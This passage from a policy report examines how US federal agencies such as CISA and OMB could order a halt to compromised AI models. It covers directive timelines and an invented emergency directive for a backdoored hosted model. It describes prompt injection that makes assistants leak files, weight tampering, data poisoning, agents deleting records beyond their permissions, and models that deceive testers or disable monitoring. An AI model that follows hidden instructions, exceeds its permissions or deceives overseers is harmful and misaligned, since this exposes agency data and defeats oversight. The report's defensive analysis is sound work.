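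### Six examples

The table applies both readings to six possible problems with an AI system at a civilian agency. In each case, CISA would also have to show that the threat was substantial.

| Problem | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions make an assistant leak files | Directive possible | Directive possible |
| Someone tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior | Directive possible | Directive possible |
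| An agent deletes records beyond its permissions | Directive possible | Directive possible |
| A model makes wrong benefit decisions within its permissions | An incident if the decisions break the law, but probably no directive | No directive |
| A vendor's silent update changes a model's behavior | An incident if the update breaks an agency policy; directive possible if it also threatens security | Directive possible if the change was unauthorized or created a security risk |
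| Tests show deception, but no harm has occurred | Possibly an incident if a violation is imminent; directive possible if security is at risk | Directive possible if the deception points to a security risk |

An assistant that summarizes email might follow an instruction in a message to send the user's files to an outside address. This is unauthorized disclosure, even though the user allowed the assistant to open the files and the outsider never logged in to the agency's network. It would be among the easiest AI incidents to fit into a directive.

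If an intruder alters a model's weights on an agency's server, the modification is plainly unauthorized. The same should be true if the intruder alters the weights before the agency downloads the model, because the agency agreed to install the maker's version, not the intruder's. SolarWinds customers were in this position when they installed the tampered update.

An attacker might poison a model's training data by publishing misleading text on the open web and waiting for a developer to collect it. CISA might have trouble calling this an unauthorized modification, because the developer would have built the poisoned model itself, without anyone breaking into its systems. But if the poisoning made the model reveal information or accept commands from the attacker, CISA could rely on its power over identified security risks.

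An AI agent that deletes case files it had no permission to touch causes unauthorized destruction, even with no attacker involved. A mistake in one office might be too small to count as a substantial threat. If many agencies used the same agent and the fault lay in the product, CISA would have a much stronger case for an order to all of them.

Suppose instead that an official gives the agent full control of a database and asks it to "clean up old records", and the agent deletes files that the agency still needs. Whether the deletion was unauthorized depends on what the official meant by "old", so a directive might be harder to defend. The agency could stop the agent on its own authority without settling that question.

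A model could wrongly reject people who qualify for benefits while reading only applications it is allowed to read and recording only decisions it is allowed to make. This could cause more harm than a small leak, and it could break the law. But Congress tied information security to unauthorized acts, and the agency authorized the model to make these decisions. CISA could argue that the wrong decisions damage the integrity of the agency's records, but by that reasoning a human clerk's honest mistake would also be a security threat.

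The answer on CISA's authority would change if an applicant had hidden instructions in a form to make the model approve a false claim. The decisions might look equally wrong in either case, so an agency would need to investigate the cause before it knew whether that authority applied.

Whether a vendor's silent update to a model is authorized depends largely on the contract. If the contract lets the vendor replace the model at any time, the update is authorized even if the new model performs worse. A change made without the agency's approval is arguably an unauthorized modification if the contract requires that approval. An authorized update could still create a security risk, for example by making the model more likely to follow instructions hidden in documents.

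America.gov shows how quickly a chatbot's behavior can change. When Associated Press reporters asked about the 2020 election on the site's first day, it answered that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the outcome. Stan reported that it began refusing "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The report does not identify who made the change. GSA runs the site, so a change made by GSA would have been authorized, but an agency using a vendor's model could see a similar shift without having chosen it.

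Contracts could require notice of such changes. GSA issued new AI contract language on October 1 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*) and planned for it to take effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Older agreements would keep their terms unless the parties changed them.

CISA can act on a reasonably suspected threat, so deception in a test could lead to a directive even if it caused no harm. The kind of deception matters more. A model that hides its access to files or disables monitoring poses an obvious security risk. Falsely saying it has finished a report makes a model unreliable, but doesn't involve unauthorized access to information. CISA would also need evidence that the behavior could occur with the settings and permissions agencies use.

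After the Hugging Face attack, the government had strong evidence of what one GPT-5.6 model could do with reduced safeguards. OpenAI still made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work by August 4, through an authorized version of ChatGPT (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). The decision may have been reasonable, since agencies received the models with different safeguards. It also suggests that dangerous behavior in a test does not automatically keep a model out of government.

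### OMB's rules on high-impact AI

Where CISA has no authority, the main government-wide rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. They require extra precautions for "high-impact" AI, a category that covers AI whose output serves as the basis for decisions on matters such as civil rights, housing, credit, employment, and health and safety (ML Strategies, 2025). A model that decides benefit claims is likely to qualify.

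Agencies must test a high-impact AI system before using it, monitor its effects, train the people who oversee it, and offer remedies or appeals to those it affects. They must pause or stop using a system that does not meet the requirements, according to the law firm Hunton. If a system performs poorly, the agency needs a plan to stop using it until the problem is fixed. If "proper risk mitigation is not possible", the agency must stop using it permanently.

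These duties apply whether the cause is an attacker, a faulty update or a poor choice of model, so they cover the incorrect decisions about benefits that CISA cannot address. But each agency has to carry them out separately. If 20 agencies used the same faulty model, each would have to assess its own use and decide whether to stop, unless OMB or the president told all of them to stop.

The high-impact category, which requires more risk management, can also be narrower than it sounds. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI tools that help evaluate job applicants likely fall outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Employment decisions are on the high-impact list, but the office distinguished them from tools that only assist the person deciding. Such a tool could still influence who gets a job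 if managers routinely accept its suggestions.

Public Citizen's case against Grok depends partly on OMB memo M-25-21. The coalition argued that agencies had to discontinue Grok because xAI had repeatedly failed to prevent severe and foreseeable harm. In a Yale Journal on Regulation essay, the group also stressed that OMB had received warnings months before the image scandal.

The warnings support the claim that the harm was foreseeable, but the memorandum's duty to stop applies only to high-impact AI. Most of the civilian uses of Grok that Reuters found, such as drafting documents, would probably not qualify. xAI's January restriction of the tools to paying users also suggests some mitigation was possible, although it would not stop those users from making abusive images. OMB could have suspended Grok as a matter of policy, but M-25-21 probably did not require every agency to drop it.

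The executive order gave the groups a stronger argument, because its requirements for accuracy and neutrality cover the language models agencies buy regardless of how they use them. Kratsios told senators that the repercussions for selling the government a model that failed those requirements were "pretty harsh". OMB issued instructions for buying such models on December 11, 2025, eleven weeks after GSA signed its agreement with xAI. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the instructions for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

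### Agency officials who can stop an AI system

Each agency's chief AI officer helps apply OMB's rules. The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* notes that agencies must "safely discontinue" AI functions that do not comply. Agencies can waive some of the minimum precautions, but they must publish the waivers and the reasons for them.

A White House fact sheet from April 2025 described AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", MeriTalk reported. An officer whose superiors expect wider use of AI may hesitate to stop a popular system, especially when the evidence is uncertain. But an officer who knows how staff use the system can find a substitute or restrict one function without disconnecting the whole product.

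The official who granted a system's authorization to operate can act more directly, by withdrawing the authorization whether or not the risk involves an unauthorized act. Withdrawal affects only the systems under that official's authority, and it is most useful when the agency knows which systems contain the model.

Officials can avoid having to withdraw a product by refusing it at the start. Reuters reported that xAI lost a bid in April 2026 to build a Grok-based product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because, according to a person familiar with the matter, it did not meet the department's requirements. The Agriculture Department, by contrast, sponsored xAI's application for FedRAMP's authorization for sensitive work. Neither department's decision bound other agencies.

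The next table compares how these bodies handled Grok with their response to Trump's order against Anthropic in February 2026.

| Body | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | No public decision more than ten months after the first letter | Several agencies still had no formal guidance beyond Trump's post after nearly three weeks |
| GSA | Kept it off USAi but offered it for purchase | Suspended it on USAi the same day |
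| Agency AI officers | No publicly known order to stop using it | AI leaders at Health and Human Services received notice within an hour, and staff lost access within hours |
| Authorizing officials | No publicly known withdrawal of an authorization | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to authorize a Claude model the next day |

The comparison is imperfect because the president had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, while the requests about Grok came from outside groups. Musk also had influence in the administration, and his Department of Government Efficiency had promoted Grok. The action against Claude therefore shows how quickly officials can act once someone senior has decided, but it gives little idea of how long they would take to recognize a harmful model and decide to act themselves.

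## How quickly directives are issued and obeyed

Officials at Health and Human Services cut staff off from Claude within hours of a presidential post, but they only had to switch off accounts. CISA's emergency directives are a better guide to how quickly the government can search and repair whole networks. CISA has often issued them on the day the public learned of a danger, with first deadlines one to seven days later. Agencies have often needed much longer to finish the work, and in many cases CISA has had only the agencies' own reports as proof that they finished it.

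### From disclosure to the first deadline

The table covers nine emergency directives and one deadline that CISA set through its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. The fourth column gives the first date by which agencies had to fix the problem or report on their fixes. The numbers in parentheses are the days since the previous date.

| Subject | Public disclosure | Order | First deadline | Evidence of completion |
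|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zerologon | August 11, 2020 | September 18 (38) | September 21 (3) | CISA closed the order in January 2026 because its catalog covered the flaw |
| SolarWinds | December 13, 2020 | December 13 (0) | December 14 (1) | Several agencies still had work to do in June 2021 |
| Microsoft Exchange | March 2, 2021 | March 3 (1) | March 5 (2) | CISA closed the order in January 2026 because its catalog covered the flaws |
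| Log4j | December 9, 2021 | December 17 (8) | December 23 (6) | All large agencies had reported by January 2022, but some had not finished |
| Ivanti | January 10, 2024 | January 19 (9) | January 22 (3) | No known public statement |
| Microsoft's email | January 19, 2024 | April 2 (74) | April 8 (6) | CISA closed the order in January 2026, saying it had achieved its objectives |
| Cisco firewalls | September 25, 2025 | September 25 (0) | September 26 (1) | CISA was still updating the order in April 2026 |
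| F5 | October 15, 2025 | October 15 (0) | October 22 (7) | No known public statement |
| Cisco SD-WAN | February 25, 2026 | February 25 (0) | February 27 (2) | CISA added new actions on March 11; no known statement of completion |
| PHP | October 20, 2026 | October 26 (6) | October 29 (3) | No known public statement |

Zerologon was a flaw that let an intruder on a Windows network take over the server that controls its accounts. Microsoft disclosed the flaw and released a patch on August 11, 2020, and CISA issued its emergency directive 38 days later, on September 18. Agencies then had three days to install the patch, so the first deadline came 41 days after disclosure.

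For the nine emergency directives, the median delay from disclosure to order was one day, and the median time from order to first deadline was three days. The two slowest orders were delayed for different reasons. Microsoft's patch for Zerologon was available in August, but CISA required agencies to install it only after researchers had published details of how to exploit the flaw. The order on email stolen from Microsoft was probably delayed because CISA lacked information, and it came only 25 days after the company disclosed further break-ins on March 8.

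The zeros in the table make CISA look faster than it was. F5, whose devices direct traffic to applications, learned of its breach on August 9, 2025, 67 days before CISA issued its order. The Justice Department had allowed the company to delay the announcement. Government agencies brought Cisco into the investigation of the firewall attacks in May 2025, four months before CISA's order on those attacks. In both cases, the vendor and CISA could prepare a fix and an order before telling the public. CISA could do the same for an AI model only if the vendor, or someone else who had noticed the problem, told it early.

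CISA also usually set more deadlines after the first. It first told agencies to apply a temporary measure by January 22, 2024, to protect Ivanti devices that let staff connect to an agency's network remotely. Attackers found ways around the measure, so agencies that had met the deadline were still exposed. On January 31, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect the devices by the end of February 2, 23 days after Ivanti had disclosed the flaws.

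### The PHP deadline was not an emergency directive

PHP is a programming language that runs most of the world's websites. In October 2026, its developers fixed two flaws that let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. CISA published an advisory on October 21, the day after the flaws caused alarm, and urged all organizations to install the new versions immediately. *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet seen anyone exploit them.

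That advice became compulsory for civilian agencies on the evening of Monday, October 26, when CISA added both flaws to its catalog and set a deadline of Thursday, October 29. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reported that CISA would not describe the attacks or name any victims. A spokesperson pointed instead to the catalog's rules, which count even a failed attempt as active exploitation. By then, security companies had reported thousands of failed attempts, and by Sunday several experts had worked out how to exploit the flaws.

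CISA used a standing order for the PHP flaw, and no emergency directive on it appears to exist. CISA could probably have issued one on October 21, since a flaw alone is enough to justify one, but it would have added little. Unlike with Log4j, agencies did not usually have to wait for dozens of vendors to build in the fix, because the PHP developers had released it themselves.

Treating the advisory as optional could have left an agency's systems exposed for the five days between the advisory and the order. It is unclear how many federal systems use PHP, so nobody outside the government can estimate how many were exposed. Greig reported that the internet-scanning company Censys counted 42 million PHP services worldwide, of which more than 10 million, about a quarter, had received the fix in the first week after October 21.

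### Directive 26-04 and its three-day deadline

On June 10, 2026, CISA replaced its main patching rules, Binding Operational Directive 22-01, with Directive 26-04. Directive 22-01 had generally given agencies two weeks to fix a flaw newly added to CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, regardless of the danger. Deadlines now depend on how dangerous each flaw is on each system. CISA made the change partly because attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" once a patch is out (*BOD 26-04*, 2026).

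Agencies set each deadline by answering four yes-or-no questions:

- Can people outside the agency reach the system over a public network?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, as opposed to partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for each flaw. Only the agency that runs the system can answer the first, because the answer depends on where that agency has placed the system.

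The four questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. The deadlines below come from the directive's table, as reproduced in *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, a guide from CERT/CC, a security center at Carnegie Mellon University. "Check" means the agency must also look for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

| System and type of attack | In catalog, total control | In catalog, partial control | Not in catalog, total control | Not in catalog, partial control |
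|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly exposed, can be automated | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days | 14 days |
| Publicly exposed, cannot be automated | 3 days and check | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Internal, can be automated | 3 days and check | 14 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Internal, cannot be automated | 14 days | 14 days | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |

The five combinations that require action within three days are those with at least three yes answers out of four. Published summaries often misstate this rule or give only part of it. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a security company's guide, gives three days for every catalog flaw that allows total control, but the table allows 14 days if the system is internal and the attack cannot be automated. Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, describes the three-day deadline as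 applying to flaws that meet all four conditions, but reproduces the full table with all five combinations.

The PHP flaws fit the three-day group because they were in the catalog, they affected public websites, and an attacker who can run any command on a server may well gain total control of it. It is less clear which directive gave the October deadline its legal force, because agencies do not have to meet the new timelines until December 7, 2026, so there is no record yet of how well they meet them.

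If a flaw that is not in the catalog allows an automated attack and total control, an agency has three days to fix it on a public system but 60 days once it takes that system off the public network. Agencies therefore have a reason to disconnect first and repair later, which could also suit an AI system that takes weeks to repair. However, if CISA then adds the flaw to the catalog, the deadline for the internal system drops from 60 days to three.

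CISA's accompanying guidance recommends a timeline for the three days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Agencies should decide within two hours of a catalog listing whether they need to investigate, begin containing affected systems after six to 24 hours, and finish a report within 72 hours. Because the timeline is only a recommendation, an agency that takes longer to begin containment can still meet the directive's deadline.

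Opinions differ on whether a three-day deadline is realistic. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA tested the rules on data from one large agency and found that only 1% of its flaws fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the section responsible for the catalog, expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, called the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and noted that the guidance does not address flaws without a patch.

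Both sides could be right, because one percent of a very large number of flaws may still be a lot of urgent work, and a single agency's data cannot show how the work would affect smaller agencies. The missing patch matters more for AI, because nobody may know how to repair a tampered model on the day someone discovers the tampering. The flaw may also lack the identifying number that the catalog uses. CISA would then need an emergency directive to set a deadline.

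### What agencies had done by the deadline

When CISA announced the directive, two of its officials cited figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. In 2025, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. The officials' statement, quoted by CyberScoop, refers to "organizations" in general, so the figures are evidence that patching is getting harder everywhere, but they do not measure how well federal agencies obey CISA.

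GAO's 2020 report on the department's directives provides a better, though older, measure. It examined a 2015 order that gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws in systems reachable from the internet. Over four years, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 such flaws on time, or 69%. The department checked the results with its own scans rather than relying on agencies' reports. Compliance reached 87% in 2017 and then fell, which officials blamed on the 35-day government shutdown that began in December 2018.

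The 30-day order was also easier to obey than an emergency directive because agencies had ten times as long as the median first deadline in the table above. But it was harder in that it covered a steady stream of flaws, and nobody called senior officials to a meeting about each one. Agencies seem to respond better to a rare, named order than to a list that grows every week. All the large agencies reported on Log4j within weeks, while auditors later found thousands of overdue catalog flaws at the Internal Revenue Service and the Interior Department.

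Directive 22-01 required agencies to report on the flaws in the catalog but did not penalize those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

Agencies can also report success by mistake. They had to tell CISA by October 2, 2025, what they had done about their Cisco firewalls. On November 12, CISA announced that some devices agencies had marked as "patched" were running a version that was still vulnerable. The agencies had apparently installed an update and believed they were finished. CISA caught the mistake because its reporting form asked for the software version as well as a yes or no, but the devices had stayed exposed for almost seven weeks after the order.

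Between January 23 and 26, 2024, intruders used an Ivanti device to get into CISA's own system for assessing security at chemical plants. The first deadline in the agency's Ivanti order had passed on January 22.

An agency can be breached before its deadline to fix a flaw has passed. On June 30, 2024, the developers of GeoServer, a program for sharing maps, disclosed a serious flaw. Attackers used the flaw to enter a civilian agency's GeoServer on July 11. CISA added the flaw to its catalog on July 15, with a deadline in early August. On July 24, the attackers entered a second GeoServer at the same agency. CISA published the case in September 2025.

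Under Directive 26-04, the agency would have had until July 18 to fix the second server, assuming the flaw met at least three of the four conditions. Meeting that deadline could have prevented the July 24 break-in, but not the one on July 11, because the agency was among the first victims and CISA had not yet listed the flaw.

CISA's closure of ten old directives in January 2026 is limited evidence that agencies obeyed them. According to HSToday, CISA closed seven of them, including those on Zerologon and Exchange, because its catalog now covered the same flaws. Agencies may not have repaired every machine by then.

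### CISA's capacity

Checking the results of an order takes many more people than writing it. CISA had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and lost roughly a third of them that year. DiMolfetta reported in October 2026 that the agency had set a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities while it rebuilt. In November, its leaders gave staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and CISA's ability to respond, according to *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

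The cuts did not noticeably slow CISA in issuing orders. It published all three of the table's emergency directives from 2025 and 2026 on the day of disclosure, two of them during lapses in funding. The F5 order came two weeks into the government-wide shutdown that began on October 1, 2025, for which CISA had planned to keep only 889 of its about 2,540 employees at work. The order on Cisco SD-WAN, equipment that manages connections between offices, came 11 days after the Department of Homeland Security's funding lapsed in February 2026.

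The shutdowns' effect on compliance is harder to determine. Agencies' reports on the Cisco firewalls were due on the second day of the 2025 shutdown, and CISA took until November 12 to announce that some of the fixes were incomplete. Missing staff may explain part of that delay, but CISA has not given a reason, and reading device lists from a hundred agencies takes time even without a shutdown. GAO's earlier finding that officials blamed a shutdown for late repairs makes the connection plausible.

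Agencies that lack skilled staff depend on CISA most. CISA offered them technical help in the SolarWinds, Log4j and Cisco orders. An incident that hit many small agencies at once would strain a smaller CISA workforce. An order about an AI model might strain it further, because CISA would need people who can examine models as well as people who know firewalls. There appears to be no public count of how many CISA staff can examine models.

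### Containing attacks by AI agents

By the end of November 2026, CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used AI agents, including some at civilian agencies. It described them in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated November 30 that it sent to subscribers on December 1. Agentic offensive frameworks are programs, such as ARTEX and PentAGI, that let AI agents automate stages of an attack.

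According to the alert, the agents use the same methods and exploit the same flaws as human attackers, but they work faster and against more targets. CISA's advice is therefore partly familiar. The agency recommends that organizations take systems off the internet where possible, patch the riskiest flaws first, and limit each account to the access it needs. It also recommends watching for sudden bursts of activity and for security tools that stop working.

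CISA's newer advice tells organizations to choose in advance who can contain an attack, and to approve and test the actions those people may take. A technician who notices an intruder at 2 a.m. could then isolate a server without waiting for an executive's approval. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) also highlights this advance authorization.

Following the alert is voluntary, even for civilian agencies, although CISA had seen attacks on them. CISA could have issued an emergency directive, since break-ins at agencies are the clearest ground for one. But each past directive named a product or a known breach, and these attacks have no single product that agencies could disconnect. CISA could have ordered agencies to prepare the containment measures by a set date, though a standing directive would suit that order better than an emergency one. The alert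 does refer agencies to Directive 26-04, which sets compulsory patching deadlines.

Other bodies published similar advice that autumn. In October, NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue AI agents, from preparation to reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). On December 1, the FBI's director promoted Countershift, a six-step program meant to help organizations respond faster and report intrusions (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

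### Are days fast enough?

CISA's emergency directives are too slow to protect the first victim of an AI incident. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face in about half the time allowed by CISA's shortest first deadline, and CISA has to issue a directive before that time starts to run. Some of an agent's steps, such as trying a stolen password on many machines, take only minutes.

A directive that takes days can still protect organizations that haven't been attacked yet, because agents exploit known flaws and an attack on one department warns the others. In the GeoServer case, a three-day deadline could have saved the second server but not the first. However, the benefit shrinks as agents attack more organizations at once. If an attacker can try the same flaw at a hundred agencies in one afternoon, the directive will come too late for all of them.

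Only controls that are already in place can take effect within minutes. An agency can set a system to revoke an account's access when the account suddenly opens thousands of files, or to cut a server's connection to the internet when its antivirus program stops. The Secretary of Homeland Security has an untried power to block traffic directly, but the formal steps it requires would make it slower.

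Automatic controls will also stop systems that are working properly. An AI agent that summarizes a year of case files may look much like one that is stealing them. Attackers who learn what triggers a shutdown could cause one. When many agencies use the same security product, one error in it can affect all of them. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines around the world.

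Acting quickly can also destroy evidence, for example if a control switches off a machine before anyone has copied its memory. Inside Privacy reports that the guidance for Directive 26-04 tells agencies to coordinate containment with evidence collection for this reason, and to avoid alerting the attacker too early.

How certain an alarm must be to justify halting a system depends on the harm a mistake would cause. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *H* the harm that an immediate halt would prevent, and *C* the harm caused by halting a system that was behaving normally. A halt is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*).

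Suppose, for illustration, that a real intrusion would do 500 units of harm. If a wrongful halt would only pause an office assistant for an hour and do one unit of harm, the control should act whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds 1/501, or about 0.2%. If a wrongful halt would stop benefit payments and do 200 units of harm, the control should act only when that chance exceeds 200/700, or about 29%. An agency could reasonably let a program decide alone whether to pause the assistant but keep a person in charge of decisions to stop payments.

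The best automatic actions are narrow and easy to undo, such as suspending one agent's credentials or blocking its internet access for an hour while people decide whether to go further. This depends on someone being available to look at the alarm, and even then they may not intervene. OpenAI's staff saw an alarm during a test in June 2026 and let the test continue. Agencies would also need to test the controls on ordinary work before relying on them, because the harm from a wrongful halt is hard to predict.

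## What a directive for a compromised AI model would contain

CISA does not appear to have issued a directive about an AI model, so drafting one is the easiest way to find out what it would need to contain. The case below and the order that goes with it are invented.

On Monday, March 1, 2027, the company that makes Model X, a hosted language model, tells CISA that an intruder broke into its servers. On February 8, the intruder replaced version 3.2 of the model with an altered copy. When this copy reads a document containing a certain phrase, it follows whatever instructions come after the phrase, which could include sending files to an outside address. The company has found one such phrase and cannot rule out others. It hopes to return its customers to version 3.1 within days but does not yet know how the intruder got in. It is keeping version 3.2 online because thousands of businesses depend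 on it.

Twenty civilian agencies use Model X. Twelve have their own accounts, and eight use it only through other vendors' products, some without knowing it. Most use it to draft and summarize. Four let it act as an AI agent that can change records or send email, and one uses it to sort benefit claims. CISA issues its order at 6 p.m. that Monday.

### The finding

> **Background.** An intruder has altered version 3.2 of Model X, which agencies use directly and through other products. Since February 8, 2027, the altered version has followed instructions hidden in documents. CISA has determined that this poses an unacceptable risk to federal information systems and requires emergency action, because the model is widely used, it has access to agency files and accounts, and the potential for unauthorized disclosure or changes is high.

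This closely follows the SolarWinds order, which CISA based on current attacks against a widely used product, a high potential for compromise, and the grave impact of a successful compromise.

The version number is less useful here than it was for Orion. An Orion version was a fixed set of files, but a vendor can change a hosted model without renaming it. Version 3.2 was safe until February 8, so the finding needs a date as well. It also has to cover any copies that cloud providers run for their own customers.

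CISA's authority is fairly clear in this case because an intruder changed the model without authorization. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or controls. A deliberately backdoored model's actions count as instructed because an attacker is behind them. Under that definition, the compromise of Model X is a cyberattack rather than a control incident, and the usual procedures for cyberattacks apply.

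CISA might not know the cause on the first evening. If the company had noticed only that the model was sending files to strange addresses, the cause could be an intruder, a faulty update or the model's own behavior. The statute lets CISA act on a reasonable suspicion, so the finding could describe the suspected leak of agency files without stating a cause.

### Finding every use

> **Action 1.** By 5 p.m. on Tuesday, March 2, list every system that sends data to Model X through the agency's own accounts. By 5 p.m. on Friday, March 5, list every product from another vendor that sends data to the model. Search contracts, cloud bills, login records and network logs as well as the AI use case inventory.

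A search for the compromised model would naturally start with the inventory of federal AI uses. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted about half of all the uses, 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). A search for a live model could set aside many of the rest.

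Even the totals are uncertain. Government Executive reports that federal AI uses grew 105% from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the growth at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. The two probably used different editions of the 2024 count.

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not report their AI uses to OMB, and other agencies leave national security uses out of their inventories, but CISA's directives would not cover most of those systems anyway. FedScoop notes that the inventories also exclude most research and development. This gap is more serious because a laboratory's experiment with Model X could leak files as easily as a finished tool.

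GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found other omissions in the Internal Revenue Service's June 2025 inventory, which had 126 active uses. The public could not see 65 of them because they were too sensitive or were exempt research. That would not hinder CISA much, since agencies could search their internal lists. But GAO also identified several AI tools that were missing even from the internal list. Officials said the service had contracted for some of these tools to help build criminal cases.

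The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024 and released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. GAO had already found incomplete entries in agencies' fiscal 2022 inventories. Brookings adds that some offices are unsure what to report, and that some entries lack a permanent identifier for tracking them from year to year.

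Many entries do not name the model, which is the worst defect for this purpose. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 disclosures of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which it called "almost certainly an undercount". The government-wide list is also a yearly snapshot. OMB last updated the 2025 edition on April 14, 2026, so it would not include a tool an agency bought that summer.

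The company that makes Model X has a better list, because it knows which accounts have used the model since February 8. No such list existed for Log4j, which anyone could download without an account. On the first evening, CISA should ask Model X's maker for the names of all federal customers and of every company that sells a product built on the model. Those companies can then identify their own federal customers. CISA can only ask for these names. FedRAMP could send its emergency message to the certified vendors at the same time, and its default deadlines would bring most of the answers by Thursday.

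Some vendors will not say whether their products use Model X, so the draft needs a default rule based on what each product can do. If a product reads documents from outside the agency and can also send messages or change records, the agency should assume it uses Model X and turn off its AI features by Friday evening. If the product only suggests wording for staff to edit, the agency could wait until Monday.

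### Disconnecting the model

> **Action 2.** By 11:59 p.m. on Monday, March 1, withdraw every known permission that lets Model X change records, send messages or run commands. By 11:59 p.m. on Tuesday, March 2, stop sending agency data to Model X. For uses discovered later, do both within 24 hours.

Agencies would have six hours for the first step and 30 hours for the second. Both deadlines seem feasible for uses the agency already knows about, since Health and Human Services cut off its staff's access to Claude within hours. Removing permissions comes first because hidden instructions do the most damage when the model can act on them, and an agency can often remove a permission without stopping the rest of the service.

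An agency could disconnect a Cisco firewall by unplugging a cable. To disconnect a hosted model, it has to choose among several methods, most of which leave some uses running.

| Method | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw an agent's permissions | Changes to records, outgoing messages and commands | The model still receives agency data and can give misleading answers |
| Revoke the agency's access keys | Programs the agency built that use those keys | Staff logins, and products that use another vendor's keys |
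| Suspend staff accounts | Use of the chatbot by staff | Automated programs and other vendors' products |
| Disable the model in the agency's cloud account | Programs that reach the model through that account | Uses outside the account |
| Block the vendor's network addresses | Direct traffic from the agency's network | Traffic that passes through a cloud provider or another company |
| Turn off the AI features of another vendor's product | That product's use of the model | The agency may need the product's vendor to do it |
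| The vendor stops serving the model | All use of the vendor's servers | Copies that other companies host |

An access key is a secret code that a program sends with each request to identify the customer to the vendor. Revoking one takes minutes, but an agency may have issued dozens to different offices. The order should require the twelve agencies with their own accounts to revoke the keys, suspend the staff accounts and block the addresses, because each method stops some access that the others miss. The other eight agencies would have to turn off features inside the products they bought.

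The last method would be the fastest and most complete, but CISA cannot order it. The company might agree to stop serving version 3.2 to government customers while continuing to serve its private customers.

Preparation could make all of this much easier. The October key practices recommend sending an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway, limiting the agent's access to what its task requires, and building ways to stop it quickly. They are mainly for organizations that train or test agents, but note that some of the practices may also apply to organizations that deploy them. An agency with such a gateway could cut off Model X by changing one rule, and the gateway's records would show which offices had used the model.

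Companies and other groups asked NIST for similar safeguards when it invited comments on the security of AI agents. According to the Technology Policy Institute's (2026) summary of the filings, the most common requests included credentials limited to one agent's task, minimal access, and monitoring with a way to undo an agent's actions.

### Searching for damage without a file to check

> **Action 3.** Preserve the model's inputs, outputs and recorded actions since February 8. By Friday, March 12, reset every password and key that Model X could read, isolate any notes or instructions it stored, and review the code it wrote and the changes it made to accounts and records.

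The password resets in the SolarWinds directive carry over directly, since an AI agent with access to email and databases may hold credentials for both. In January 2021, CISA also told agencies to label and isolate backups of the backdoored Orion versions so nobody would reinstall them by accident. Agencies don't have backups of a hosted model, but they may have notes that it saved for later tasks. Those notes would need the same treatment, because an intruder could have used Model X to plant an instruction in them that a substitute model might follow.

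Agencies also have to check the model's work. If Model X wrote a program in February, that program will keep running after the agency disconnects the model, and it will still contain any flaw the intruder had the model insert. Twenty agencies can't review three weeks of output in full by March 12, so the draft should direct them to start with code in public-facing systems, new accounts, and changes the model made without human approval.

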